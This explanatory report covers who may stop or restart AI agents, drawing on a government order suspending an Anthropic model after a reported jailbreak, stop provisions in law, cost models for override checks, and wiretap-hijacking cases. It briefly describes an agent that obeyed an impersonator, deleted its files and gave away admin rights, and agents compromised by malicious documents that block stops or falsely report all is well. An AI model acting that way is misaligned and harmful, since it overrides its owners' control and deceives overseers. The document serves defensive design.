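The trigger was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials on the Thursday night that it had jailbroken the model, or got past its safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning.

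Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to respond. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that officials first asked the company to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours and that it refused. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source said the company was given 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call, with no details of the threat. The binding order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Axios attributes the letter to the White House, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying the Commerce Department sent it.

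The order was an export control that applied to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Everyone lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted on national security grounds because officials feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to reach abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. One official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports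 that officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

Anthropic replied that the evidence didn't justify the order. It said the government had described only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if such a finding were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, also told Axios that the response seemed disproportionate.

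The two sides disagreed less about whether the government should have the power to stop a model than about whether the evidence justified using it. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a transparent process set out in law. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, ridicules the alleged jailbreak, yet believes that the White House needs the power to demand a model's removal and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down. The government never published a specific finding, so outsiders can't tell whether its fear was justified. A government may have good reasons to keep a vulnerability secret, but secrecy also hides any mistake the government makes. An independent reviewer with access to classified material could check the evidence without publishing it.

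Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (GovConWire). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated technique. It also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

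If the payment company's agents had run on Fable 5, they would have stopped on a Friday evening and stayed idle until July, and nobody at the company could have shortened the wait. Anthropic's other models remained available, so a company that had already tested its agents on one of them could have switched over the weekend. A company that depends on a single model in effect lets its supplier, and its supplier's government, stop its business.

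### What the law requires

Few laws settle who may stop an AI system. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies surveyed in Perez's *The Law of Stop* have binding stop provisions: the EU AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Of these, only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for halting a running system. The other four apply to a service or its use. The Californian law, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the required labels. Perez chose the forty himself and concedes that the list is probably incomplete.

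Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that puts it on the market, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must suspend use if it has reason to think that using it according to its instructions may create a risk. The decision to stop therefore belongs to the deployer, and no public authority may press the button, though national authorities can order a system's withdrawal or recall, and the European Commission can review whether some of these measures were justified. The Act doesn't specify what evidence an overseer needs or who may restart the system.

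The stop requirement doesn't apply yet, and an agent that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act anyway, so the payment company would be following Article 14 as good practice.

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse, which gives it some protection against a mistaken request. But the Act only lets the science minister recommend that companies adopt such safety measures in advance, so an agency could request a shutdown of a system that has no shutdown mechanism. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation,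 but adds no power to halt a running system.

The US Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a serious incident, as defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures, including a shutdown.

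To guard against wrongful orders, the bill would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and require the Secretary to answer within five days. A federal appeals court could then review the order. The company would have to obey in the meantime, which is sensible if the danger is real but makes a mistaken order expensive. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. *The Law of Stop* recommends that every emergency order state its reasons, expire unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and name the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met.

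As of the article's October version, the bill had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law. On 12 November Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill switch requirements as proposals. They link to a Senate bill, S. 5417, legislation from Representative Kean, and the executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. According to the title of its announcement, that order is meant to accelerate independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", which is an earlier step than deciding who may use one. An executive order mainly directs the state's own agencies, and a general duty on companies would probably need a statute. Perez found in an October survey that existing state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

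For now, most companies have to write their own rules on who may stop an agent, and nearly all have to do the same for restarting one.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Aviation offers a model for both stopping and restarting an agent. In March 2019, within days of a second fatal crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. The order set no end date. The agency lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again. The aircraft's return depended on proof that the danger had been removed, not on the accident investigation being finished.

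The same asymmetry makes financial sense for the payment company. Suppose a needless stop costs it $5,000 in staff time and late fees. In a genuine emergency, the company loses $20,000 a minute, so if a manager took five minutes to approve each stop, every emergency would cost an extra $100,000. Requiring approval would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 20 needless stops for every genuine one. Restarting too early is harder to justify, because the company would resume losing $20,000 a minute if the bank details were still wrong, whereas waiting another half hour would mostly annoy suppliers.

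So any clerk should be able to stop the agents without approval, but two people should have to agree to restart them. At least one of the two should not be responsible for clearing the backlog. Together, they should confirm that someone has corrected the import, compare a sample of account numbers with earlier invoices, and establish which payments went out. They can then restart a single copy and watch it for ten minutes. It pays one $500 invoice a minute, so this puts at most $5,000 at risk, compared with $200,000 if they restarted all 40 copies.

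Suppose an angry employee wants to disrupt the company and presses the button every Friday afternoon. The company can no longer rely on the arithmetic, because this person can easily exceed 20 needless stops and will choose the worst moment for each. A demanding restart makes the sabotage more effective, since each press causes four hours of disruption if restarting takes four hours. It also makes honest clerks more reluctant to press the button.

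Railways have long had this problem. One British operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways still have the alarms, and people who misuse them face fines. The payment company is better placed than a railway, because its software can record who pressed the button without making anyone wait. After the second unexplained Friday stop, the company can take the button away from just the employee who pressed it.

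The company can also make the restart rules depend on what the operators find. If the account numbers match and the clerk's concern has an innocent explanation, one operator on duty could restart a single copy within minutes and bring back the rest after watching it. A saboteur would then gain minutes of downtime instead of hours. The two-person rule would apply if the operators found a fault or if nobody could explain what the clerk had seen. A lone operator may be too quick to accept an innocent explanation, so the restart should still begin with one copy.

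An outsider may also try to use the stop. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. The shutdown was probably the least harmful of the three. A stop button should therefore only stop the agent, and the agent should not help decide who may press it. Someone who steals a clerk's password could halt the payments but not redirect them.

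An easy stop is hardest to justify when the agents protect something. If a company uses agents to block cyberattacks, an intruder may try to stop them first, and every minute they stay off helps the intruder. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider a similar danger, that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Stopping such agents should switch the work to a simpler backup, such as a fixed list of blocked addresses. If no backup exists, only named operators should be able to stop the agents, and at least one of them must be on duty at all hours.

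## Deciding how much checking to require in an emergency

Once any clerk may press the stop button, the company has to decide what the software should require before it acts. A single tap might be enough. The software could require a second factor, which is proof of identity beyond the password, such as a code sent to a phone or a small physical key. Or it could wait until a second person agrees. Each extra check delays people who have a good reason to use the override.

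### How checks affect care

The closest thing to a hospital trial took place at a primary care clinic in Indiana. *Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records* (Tierney, Alpert and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that let patients decide how much of their records the clinic could see. Patients could hide everything or only the most sensitive data, such as HIV status, drug and alcohol use or mental health. The software then blanked out those data on clinicians' screens, but not in free-text reports. Clinicians could press a "break the glass" button to see the hidden data. According to HealthExec's *Study finds almost half of patients withhold information in their EMR*, the program recorded the time of each press, the patient and the data displayed.

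Eight of the clinic's nine eligible doctors took part, along with all 23 staff and 105 patients. Over six months, 92 of the patients came back, and 43 of those had hidden something. Clinicians broke the glass for six of the 43 (14%), ten times in all. They never did so for the 49 returning patients who had hidden nothing.

Tierney and colleagues conclude that clinicians seldom overrode their patients' wishes. But 92 of the clinicians' 102 button presses were for patients who weren't in the study and presumably had nothing hidden. Nobody had told the clinicians which patients had enrolled, so some may have pressed the button just to find out whether anything was missing. The payment company can avoid such unnecessary overrides by clearly marking which supplier records are locked.

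The clinicians were unhappy with the arrangement. Although 54% agreed that patients should control who sees their records, 58% thought that restrictions could harm their relationships with patients, and 71% thought that the quality of care would suffer. HealthExec reports that some objected strongly because they didn't want to be responsible for unsafe care. These are predictions by people who had reason to dislike the system. The clinic was too small to test them, because overrides affected only six patients and even a serious effect on health would have been hard to detect.

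Researchers in Norway have asked health workers whether monitoring alone keeps them from looking at information they need. Hystad (2014) reports two such surveys in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access control in Norwegian hospitals. The earlier one is *Helsepersonells håndtering av pasientopplysninger*, a 2008 article by Andresen and Aasland in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association. Of the 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers they surveyed, 5.1% (about 20 people) said that at least once they had not read information they should have, because the log would show that they had opened it.

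The other is a 2011 University of Agder master's thesis by Økland, Haumann and Christiansen, *Urettmessig tilegnelse av taushetsbelagte opplysninger fra kliniske IT-systemer*. Of 264 health workers at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed slightly or completely that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for professional reasons.

The two figures do not establish a trend, because the surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, and it is easier to agree slightly with a statement than to report something one has done. Norway also changed its law between the surveys. *Tilgang til og videreformidling av helseopplysninger* (Andresen, 2011) recounts that a prosecutor had found no legal basis for punishing a manager who snooped in records but told nobody what they contained. Parliament closed that gap in May 2008 by banning staff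 from reading records without a reason connected to care or some other legal ground, and staff may well have become more cautious afterwards. Both figures show that some honest staff hold back when they know the system is logging them, but not how often they do it.

In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing a task, about five times as many as had held back because of the log. Hystad also cites a 2011 study by Faxvaag and colleagues, who surveyed 206 hospital workers about the effects of access control. They found that 37% said work got postponed and 25% said they didn't check the patient's record before giving care. Faxvaag and colleagues could not explain why, though staff complained that logging in took too long. If slow logins were the reason, a check meant to protect the record led some staff to treat patients without reading it.

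Hystad's own research is more reassuring. He asked a panel of users and a panel of system administrators at a Norwegian hospital trust to rank the main problems with access control. The users found it slow and awkward to grant themselves access to a record, but missing information was not among their most important complaints. Hystad infers that patient safety seems to be intact, probably because staff could always use the override. The same trust had given staff broader ordinary access than it originally wanted, partly because they found the override cumbersome. So if a check is too demanding, an organization may replace it with something weaker than a moderate check.

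In the United States, the argument is about how many records should have a check at all. Many hospital employees are also patients where they work, and some hospitals require break-glass access to the records of all employees and their immediate families to keep colleagues out. The American Medical Association argues against this blanket rule in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, because the federal privacy rule doesn't require it and the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. The association would rather let employees ask for the restriction. It still supports break-glass for outside users, such as another hospital's emergency department.

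The AMA, which represents the doctors who have to complete these checks, gives no figure for the time lost, but small delays add up. In a hypothetical hospital where 500 clinicians each face a 20-second check five times a day, the checks take about 14 hours of clinical time daily, nearly all of it from people with a good reason to open the record. Asking employees to opt in also leaves some of them unprotected, because they don't know about the option or don't want to draw attention by asking.

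None of these studies measured patient outcomes, so they can't show whether a stricter or looser check on break-glass harms patients. General hospital safety data don't settle the question either. *Study: Electronic Medical Record Design Flaws Can Hurt Patients* (2018) reports on an analysis of more than 1.7 million reports of safety problems. In 557 of them, about one in 3,000, the wording suggested that a hard-to-use electronic record had contributed to possible harm. Those 557 reports cover all kinds of usability problems, and people who file such reports may never realise that a 30-second delay made a difference.

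A hospital therefore can't say what a minute of checking costs. The payment company can, because its agents lose $20,000 a minute.

### A formula for choosing the check

The best check is the one with the lowest total cost, counting both the delay to people with a good reason to use the override and the damage done by those without one:

**Yearly cost = (emergencies × loss per minute × minutes of checking) + (illegitimate attempts × chance of success × damage from each)**

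An illegitimate attempt is any attempt by an outsider or an employee to use the override without proper authority or for a dishonest purpose. A stricter check usually raises the first half of the formula and lowers the second.

All the figures in this example are invented. The company has four emergencies a year, each costing $20,000 a minute until somebody uses the override. There are also ten illegitimate attempts a year to use it. One tap takes five seconds and lets half of those attempts succeed. A second factor takes 30 seconds and lets 5% succeed. Requiring two people to agree lets only 0.5% succeed, but it takes ten minutes because one of them has to find the other and explain the problem.

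A wrongful stop costs the company $15,000, three times as much as an honest false alarm. A wrongful unlock, which lets the attacker redirect suppliers' payments, costs $5 million.

| Check | Cost of delay per year | Total for the stop | Total for the unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tap | $6,667 | about $82,000 | about $25.0 million |
| Second factor | $40,000 | $47,500 | $2.54 million |
| Two people | $800,000 | about $801,000 | $1.05 million |

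For example, requiring a second factor delays the stop by half a minute in each emergency. Each delay costs $10,000, or $40,000 a year for four emergencies. Of the ten illegitimate attempts each year, 5% succeed, which is one every two years. Each wrongful stop costs $15,000, an average of $7,500 a year. The total cost for the stop with a second factor is therefore $47,500 a year.

A second factor is the cheapest check for the stop, and two people are the cheapest for the unlock. Requiring two people for both would cost the company an extra $753,500 a year, almost all of it from waiting for the stop, while requiring only a second factor for both would cost an extra $1.49 million, mostly from fraud.

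The table overstates the cost of the two-person unlock, because it counts a loss of $20,000 for every minute the clerk spends looking for a colleague. If the clerk has already stopped the agents, the wait leads only to late fees and some angry phone calls. At, say, $100 a minute, the total for the two-person unlock falls to $254,000, while the total for the second factor is still about $2.5 million.

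### How wrong the guesses can be

The company knows how much its agents pay out each minute and can measure how long its checks take, but it can only guess how many attacks to expect and how many will succeed. These guesses can be rough as long as they fall on the right side of a threshold.

If everything else stays the same, one tap is cheapest when a wrongful use costs less than about $7,400, the second factor is cheapest from there to about $1.7 million, and requiring two people is cheapest above that. A company whose wrongful stops cost no more than an honest false alarm ($5,000) should therefore use one tap. So should a company that expects fewer than five illegitimate attempts a year, even if each successful one costs $15,000.

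The success rates can also be somewhat wrong without changing these choices. For the stop, a second factor remains better than one tap as long as it lets through fewer than about 28% of attempts. For the unlock, two people remain better than a second factor as long as fewer than about 3.5% of attempts succeed.

Approvers can easily fall short of that second threshold. The 0.5% figure assumes that the second person catches nine out of ten attempts that get past the second factor. A tired colleague who approves whatever appears on the screen catches none of them, so the success rate goes back up to 5%. The company then pays $800,000 for the delay and $2.5 million for the fraud, which is worse than having no second person at all. The approver has to catch about three in ten attempts to make the delay worthwhile. One real check would be to phone the supplier on a number from an old invoice before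 agreeing to a change of bank details.

The number of attempts may also depend on the check. People are more likely to try an override that works half the time than one that almost never works, so the formula probably understates the harm from requiring only one tap. To see whether this changes which check is best, a company can double the number of attempts in the one-tap row.

An average also doesn't show how likely a ruinous loss is. With a second factor on the unlock, the company has about a 40% chance of losing $5 million at least once in a given year. With two people, the chance is about 5%. If a $5 million loss would bankrupt the company, that difference matters more than the yearly totals, and the company should require two people even if the second factor comes out slightly better in the formula.

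### Making the override less powerful

The unlock is expensive under all three checks because it can do $5 million of damage. The company can reduce the possible damage by limiting what the unlock allows. Suppose the clerk's unlock lets one person correct only one supplier's bank details, and the system then limits payments to that supplier to $50,000 until somebody else has reviewed the change. With a second factor, the yearly cost is $40,000 for the delay and $25,000 for fraud, or $65,000 in total, compared with $1.05 million for the full unlock with two people.

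This applies the AMA's idea to money by requiring the heavier check only where the extra protection is worth the trouble. The clerk can use the limited unlock to pay the haulier who is refusing to unload, and wait for a second person before correcting everyone else's details.

The limit has to apply to the total, though. If a thief can use the limited unlock on 100 suppliers in a row, the possible damage is $5 million again. The software could allow one such unlock a day and require two people for any more.

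### Checks that fail during an outage

The formula assumes that the check works, but the fault that causes an emergency may also disable the check. For example, a network failure that corrupts the import of bank details may also take down the service that sends codes to people's phones.

Suppose the second factor fails in one emergency out of 20, and the clerk then needs 15 minutes to find an engineer who can get around it. Each failure costs $300,000, which adds an average of $60,000 a year. This raises the yearly cost of requiring a second factor for the stop from $47,500 to $107,500, so one tap becomes the better choice. The second factor is better only if it fails in fewer than about one emergency in 35, or no more than roughly once every nine years at four emergencies a year.

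Few companies could promise that for a service they don't run. A physical key that works without the network would help. The company can also set the stop to go ahead on a single tap if the second factor hasn't responded within ten seconds. An attacker who knocks out the second factor could then stop the agents, but a wrongful stop costs only $15,000. Unlocking should still require the second factor, because otherwise the attacker could use the outage to steal $5 million.

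Hospitals would find this choice harder, because nobody has a good estimate of how much harm an outage does. The effect of downtime on patients' outcomes was unknown when Harrison, Siwani and Pickering (2019) began studying outages during operations for *Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients*.

A colleague can also be unavailable. The ten minutes in the example could be the average of nine emergencies in which somebody answers within a minute and one in which nobody answers for an hour and a half. If losses grow at a constant rate, the average gives the right yearly cost. But if the company would run out of cash after an hour, the one long wait matters far more than the nine short ones.

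### Staff who hesitate because they fear blame

A clerk can lose far more time deciding whether to press the button than proving their identity. If fear of blame makes the clerk hesitate for three minutes in each emergency, the company loses $240,000 a year, six times the cost of the delay from the second factor. The formula should count this hesitation as extra minutes of checking, even though it comes from the clerk and not the software.

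The Norwegian surveys suggest that this fear is real, but the company can't use their percentages directly in the formula. The surveys count everyone who had ever held back, so someone who avoided one record in a 20-year career counts the same as someone who avoids one every week. The company needs to know how often a clerk holds back in an emergency.

The rules can make staff nervous. Sykehuset Østfold (2021), a Norwegian hospital trust, tells its staff in a leaflet that the patient record is there to be used, including for learning and teaching. The leaflet also lists the penalties for improper access, which run from a warning to dismissal and loss of the licence to practise, and says that staff can make mistakes if they don't know the law well enough. In *Mange snoker i journalene*, Hustad (2014), who chaired the Norwegian nurses' ethics council, takes a harder line and tells nurses that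 there is no such thing as "a little snooping". She writes that health workers may not read a patient's record once they are no longer responsible for the patient's care.

A nurse who wants to learn how a former patient's treatment turned out could easily think the two texts contradict each other. Strict penalties discourage snooping, but when the rules are unclear, the penalties also discourage honest use, and the nurse is safest leaving the record closed.

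The payment company can let a clerk stop the agents without first giving a reason, since being asked for one could deter a clerk who is right to press the button. The clerk can explain after the agents have stopped, when spending another five minutes typing does almost no harm.

For the unlock, the company should ask for the reason first, since the losses have already stopped and a wrong decision is expensive. Norwegian hospitals make a similar distinction. Hystad explains that in DIPS, a widely used record system, staff who need access for an ordinary reason that the rules didn't anticipate pick it from a list. Staff who use the emergency route have to type a justification. Asking them for more makes sense because that route opens nearly all of a patient's medical data, but it means that the people in the greatest hurry have the most to write. The company can avoid this by giving clerks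 a short list of reasons and asking for the full account later.

The company should also tell clerks exactly when they may use the unlock. A clerk told to use it "only in a genuine emergency" has to guess what a manager will count as genuine. A better rule would let two clerks correct a supplier's bank details if the details don't match the last paid invoice and the usual approver hasn't answered for ten minutes. Clerks would then know when they are allowed to act, and a fraudster would have to fake a mismatch that anyone can check.

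## Protecting the override from attackers

Clear rules help honest clerks, but an attacker will try to use the override without following them. An override that can change bank details is an obvious target for anyone who wants to steal from the payment company.

### What an attacker could want

Theft is only one possible aim.

| Aim | What it would mean at the payment company | Likely first sign |
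|---|---|---|
| Unlock the agents' powers | The attacker changes a supplier's bank details, and the agents pay the wrong account | The supplier asks where its money is |
| Halt the service | The attacker stops all 40 agents, perhaps to demand a ransom | Payments stop although nobody pressed the button |
| Blind the people watching | The clerk's screen shows normal payments during a theft, or idle agents while the queue empties | The bank's list of payments doesn't match the screen |
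| Make staff distrust the override | Repeated false stops lead a manager to disconnect the button | Clerks start ignoring alerts |

After a week of false stops, a clerk is more likely to dismiss a real alert on the day of a theft, so the company should investigate false stops even when each one does little damage.

The attacker may also be an agent whose model misbehaves or that has picked up instructions from a malicious document. Such an agent already runs inside the company's network and can try to reach the override controls. Authorised employees can misuse the override too, and reviewing each use afterwards offers the best chance of catching them.

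### How spies took over wiretap systems

Telephone companies have to let the police listen to calls under a court order. A wiretap is a kind of unlock because it lifts the rule that calls are private. Intruders have used wiretaps against the people they were meant to protect.

In August 2004, somebody installed hidden software in the telephone exchanges of Vodafone Greece. It copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, to other mobile phones. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee and other records.

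The intruders used wiretapping software that was already in Vodafone's exchanges. In a lawful tap, one program copied the call and a separate management program recorded the operator's request. Comparing the two programs' records would reveal any tap that nobody had requested. But Vodafone had received the copying program in a 2003 upgrade without buying the management program, so its exchanges could tap phones without keeping the request records needed to detect unauthorized taps.

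The hidden software left itself out of the exchange's lists of running programs. It could also switch off the command log and the alarm that should have reported this. In January 2005 the intruders installed an update that accidentally blocked some text messages, and Ericsson, the maker of the exchanges, found the hidden software while investigating. The evidence came from routine copies of the exchange's memory, which Ericsson could examine elsewhere.

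The investigators couldn't establish who was responsible. Vodafone had removed the software at once, which probably warned the intruders, and it later lost access logs and destroyed visitor records. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

The American case was larger. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The agencies said the hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had stolen call records and some private communications, and had copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

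CALEA, a 1994 US law, requires carriers to make such wiretaps possible. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but had not always entered through them. In two companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. As of January 2025, the government had not disclosed the methods or the specific systems targeted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) later attributed the attacks to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

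The same document describes a dispute over how much of a network a carrier must protect. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, reasoning that an intruder could reach even a well-protected switch through a neglected office system. In November, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling. It argued that the law covers only lawful wiretaps in a certain part of the network, and that voluntary cooperation with carriers was working better. Whatever the law requires, the FCC's technical point in January was sound, and it applies to the payment company's override, which isn't secure if an intruder can reach it from a badly maintained printer.

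Law enforcement's own systems are also exposed. In early 2026, intruders broke into networks that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). They got around the FBI's controls through a commercial internet provider's infrastructure, according to a notice to Congress quoted in Insurance Journal's reprint (2026). The Justice Department did not name a culprit.

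Spies can benefit from a wiretap system without issuing any commands, since its list of wiretaps shows them whom the police suspect. The payment company's override also holds information useful to attackers, such as which supplier records are unlocked and who can approve a change. Only the people who need these lists should be able to read them.

### The argument over exceptional access

Both cases bear on a long argument over exceptional access, a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key. It gave up the wider effort in 2000, after resistance from industry and some allies. When British and American leaders revived the idea, fifteen security researchers set out the case against it in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

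Their first objection is that exceptional access reverses good practice. Many systems delete each encryption key after use, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read yesterday's messages. Exceptional access requires somebody to remain able to read them. It also adds complexity, and each new feature can create flaws by interacting with others. Exceptional access features are especially hard to test because the police normally use them in secret.

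Whoever holds the keys also becomes a target, because a stolen copy opens everything the originals do. Abelson and colleagues point out that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but that the police want access too quickly for either. They give the example of Chinese agents who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. Two of those colleagues, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, had already seen the Greek case as evidence that wiretap interfaces invite abuse, according to Spinellis's blog post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (2007).

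Law enforcement officials reply that the access they want is lawful and open. James Comey, then director of the FBI, rejected the word "backdoor" and asked for a "front door" with clear legal rules. He argued that engineers could handle the security risks better by designing access in from the start than by improvising it later. Officials also complain of "warrant-proof" encryption, which keeps police out even when they have a court's permission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025). The News From The States opinion piece *Warrant-proof encrypted devices hinder law enforcement* argues that the police want only the framework that already governs phone and bank records. Darrin Jones, an FBI official, recommended a federal law requiring major technology companies to design encryption that protects privacy but permits lawful access.

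The Salt Typhoon hacks did not change the FBI's position. At a conference in Riyadh in December 2024, FBI section chief Katie Noyes said that the bureau supported encryption but wanted it managed "much like in telecommunications", according to Tech Policy Press. The comparison was a poor one, because officials had said earlier that month that the hackers were still in some carriers' networks. The Internet Society's *Solving Crime Without Breaking Encryption* (2026) argues that mandatory access would make the internet less safe for everyone.

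The researchers have the stronger technical argument, because nobody has shown that a universal system of this kind can be kept safe. But Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence for them than it may seem. The hackers also stole ordinary call records, and in at least two companies they were in the network before they reached the wiretap system. The wiretap system gave them more to steal, but it doesn't explain how they got in. The officials' strongest point is that the technical argument doesn't determine how many unsolved crimes to accept in exchange for better security.

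The payment company's override avoids several of these objections. It controls only one company's agents, its use is never secret from the owner, and the company can test it openly. It also eases the conflict between speed and safe storage, because only the stop has to be fast. A clerk can carry the stop key, since a thief could use it only to halt payments. The unlock keys can stay with several people, because there is time to reach those people once the agents have stopped. But an AI supplier that kept one master override for every customer's agents would create the kind of target the researchers warn about.

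### What each protection prevents

The first protection is a separate channel that the agents can't use. The clerk's button should reach the payment gateway over this channel, and the gateway should send its log to a computer that the agents can't alter. Otherwise an agent, or someone controlling it, could block a stop, fake an unlock or falsely report that all is well. After Salt Typhoon, cybersecurity agencies in several countries advised network engineers to manage their devices over a completely isolated network, as Nextgov reports. Prevelakis and Spinellis similarly recommend a separate monitoring computer running its own software, because the Greek exchanges' reports about themselves had been false.

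Commands sent over a separate channel still need a digital signature to prove who sent them. The clerk's device signs each command with a private key that never leaves the device, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who copies the public key can't use it to sign commands.

1. The device writes a command that names the action and the supplier records, gives an expiry time 60 seconds away and includes a random one-time number.
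2. The device signs the whole command and sends it.
3. The gateway checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one digit of a record number, the check fails.
4. The gateway rejects the command if it has expired or if the one-time number has appeared before.
5. The gateway stores the number and carries out the command.

The signature prevents forgery and alteration. The expiry time and the one-time number prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. The gateway can delete a number once its command has expired, but the gateway's clock must never run backwards, or an old command could become valid again.

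Replay is particularly dangerous for restarts. If an attacker could resend last month's restart command, the agents would start paying again in the middle of an emergency. Each restart command should therefore name the specific stop it lifts.

If an attacker gets hold of a key anyway, its narrow scope limits the damage, whereas the password in the envelope would open everything. The clerk's stop key can close the gateway and freeze the queue, but it can't reopen the gateway or unfreeze the queue. An unlock key can correct the bank details of the suppliers named in the command, but it can't raise payment limits, edit the log or authorise new keys.

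Credentials that expire quickly protect against keys that people lose or forget about. If a credential for editing a supplier's details lasts thirty minutes, neither a thief who finds it the next morning nor an employee who left last year can use it. But a program has to issue each new credential. Attackers can target that program, and if it fails during an emergency, nobody can get the new credential they need to use the override.

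### Splitting a key properly

Splitting a key prevents a single thief or deceived employee from unlocking the bank details. The obvious method is to divide a password, and an older version of Microsoft's guidance describes organisations that write one in two or three parts on separate sheets and lock them in different safes. The guidance recommends a password of at least 16 random characters.

Splitting a password in half works against a casual thief, but each half reveals part of the secret. A random 16-character password drawn from the 94 characters on a keyboard has about 4 × 10³¹ possibilities. A thief who finds one half has only eight characters left to guess, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. If the thief also has a stolen file to test guesses against, a machine making ten billion guesses a second could try them all in about a week.

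A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids this leak. To share the secret number 7, someone draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7, and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after dividing by a large prime number, which removes the hints that ordinary arithmetic would give.

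For everyday unlocks, the company can more simply give each approver a separate signing key and have the gateway require valid signatures from two approvers on its list. No single machine ever has to hold all the keys needed for an unlock, and the log records which two people approved it. Shamir's method is better for storing a backup.

The number of approvers matters as much as the method. Suppose each approver is reachable 80% of the time and has a 2% chance each year of having a key stolen.

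| Arrangement | Chance of reaching enough people | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 2% |
| Both of two people | 64% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.12% |
| Any two of five | 99% | 0.38% |

Requiring keys from any two of five people looks best for the payment company. The override is nearly always available, and the risk of theft is about a fifth of what it would be with one person. These estimates assume that each theft is independent, so they don't apply if all five people keep their keys in the same drawer.

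### Alarms and hidden paths

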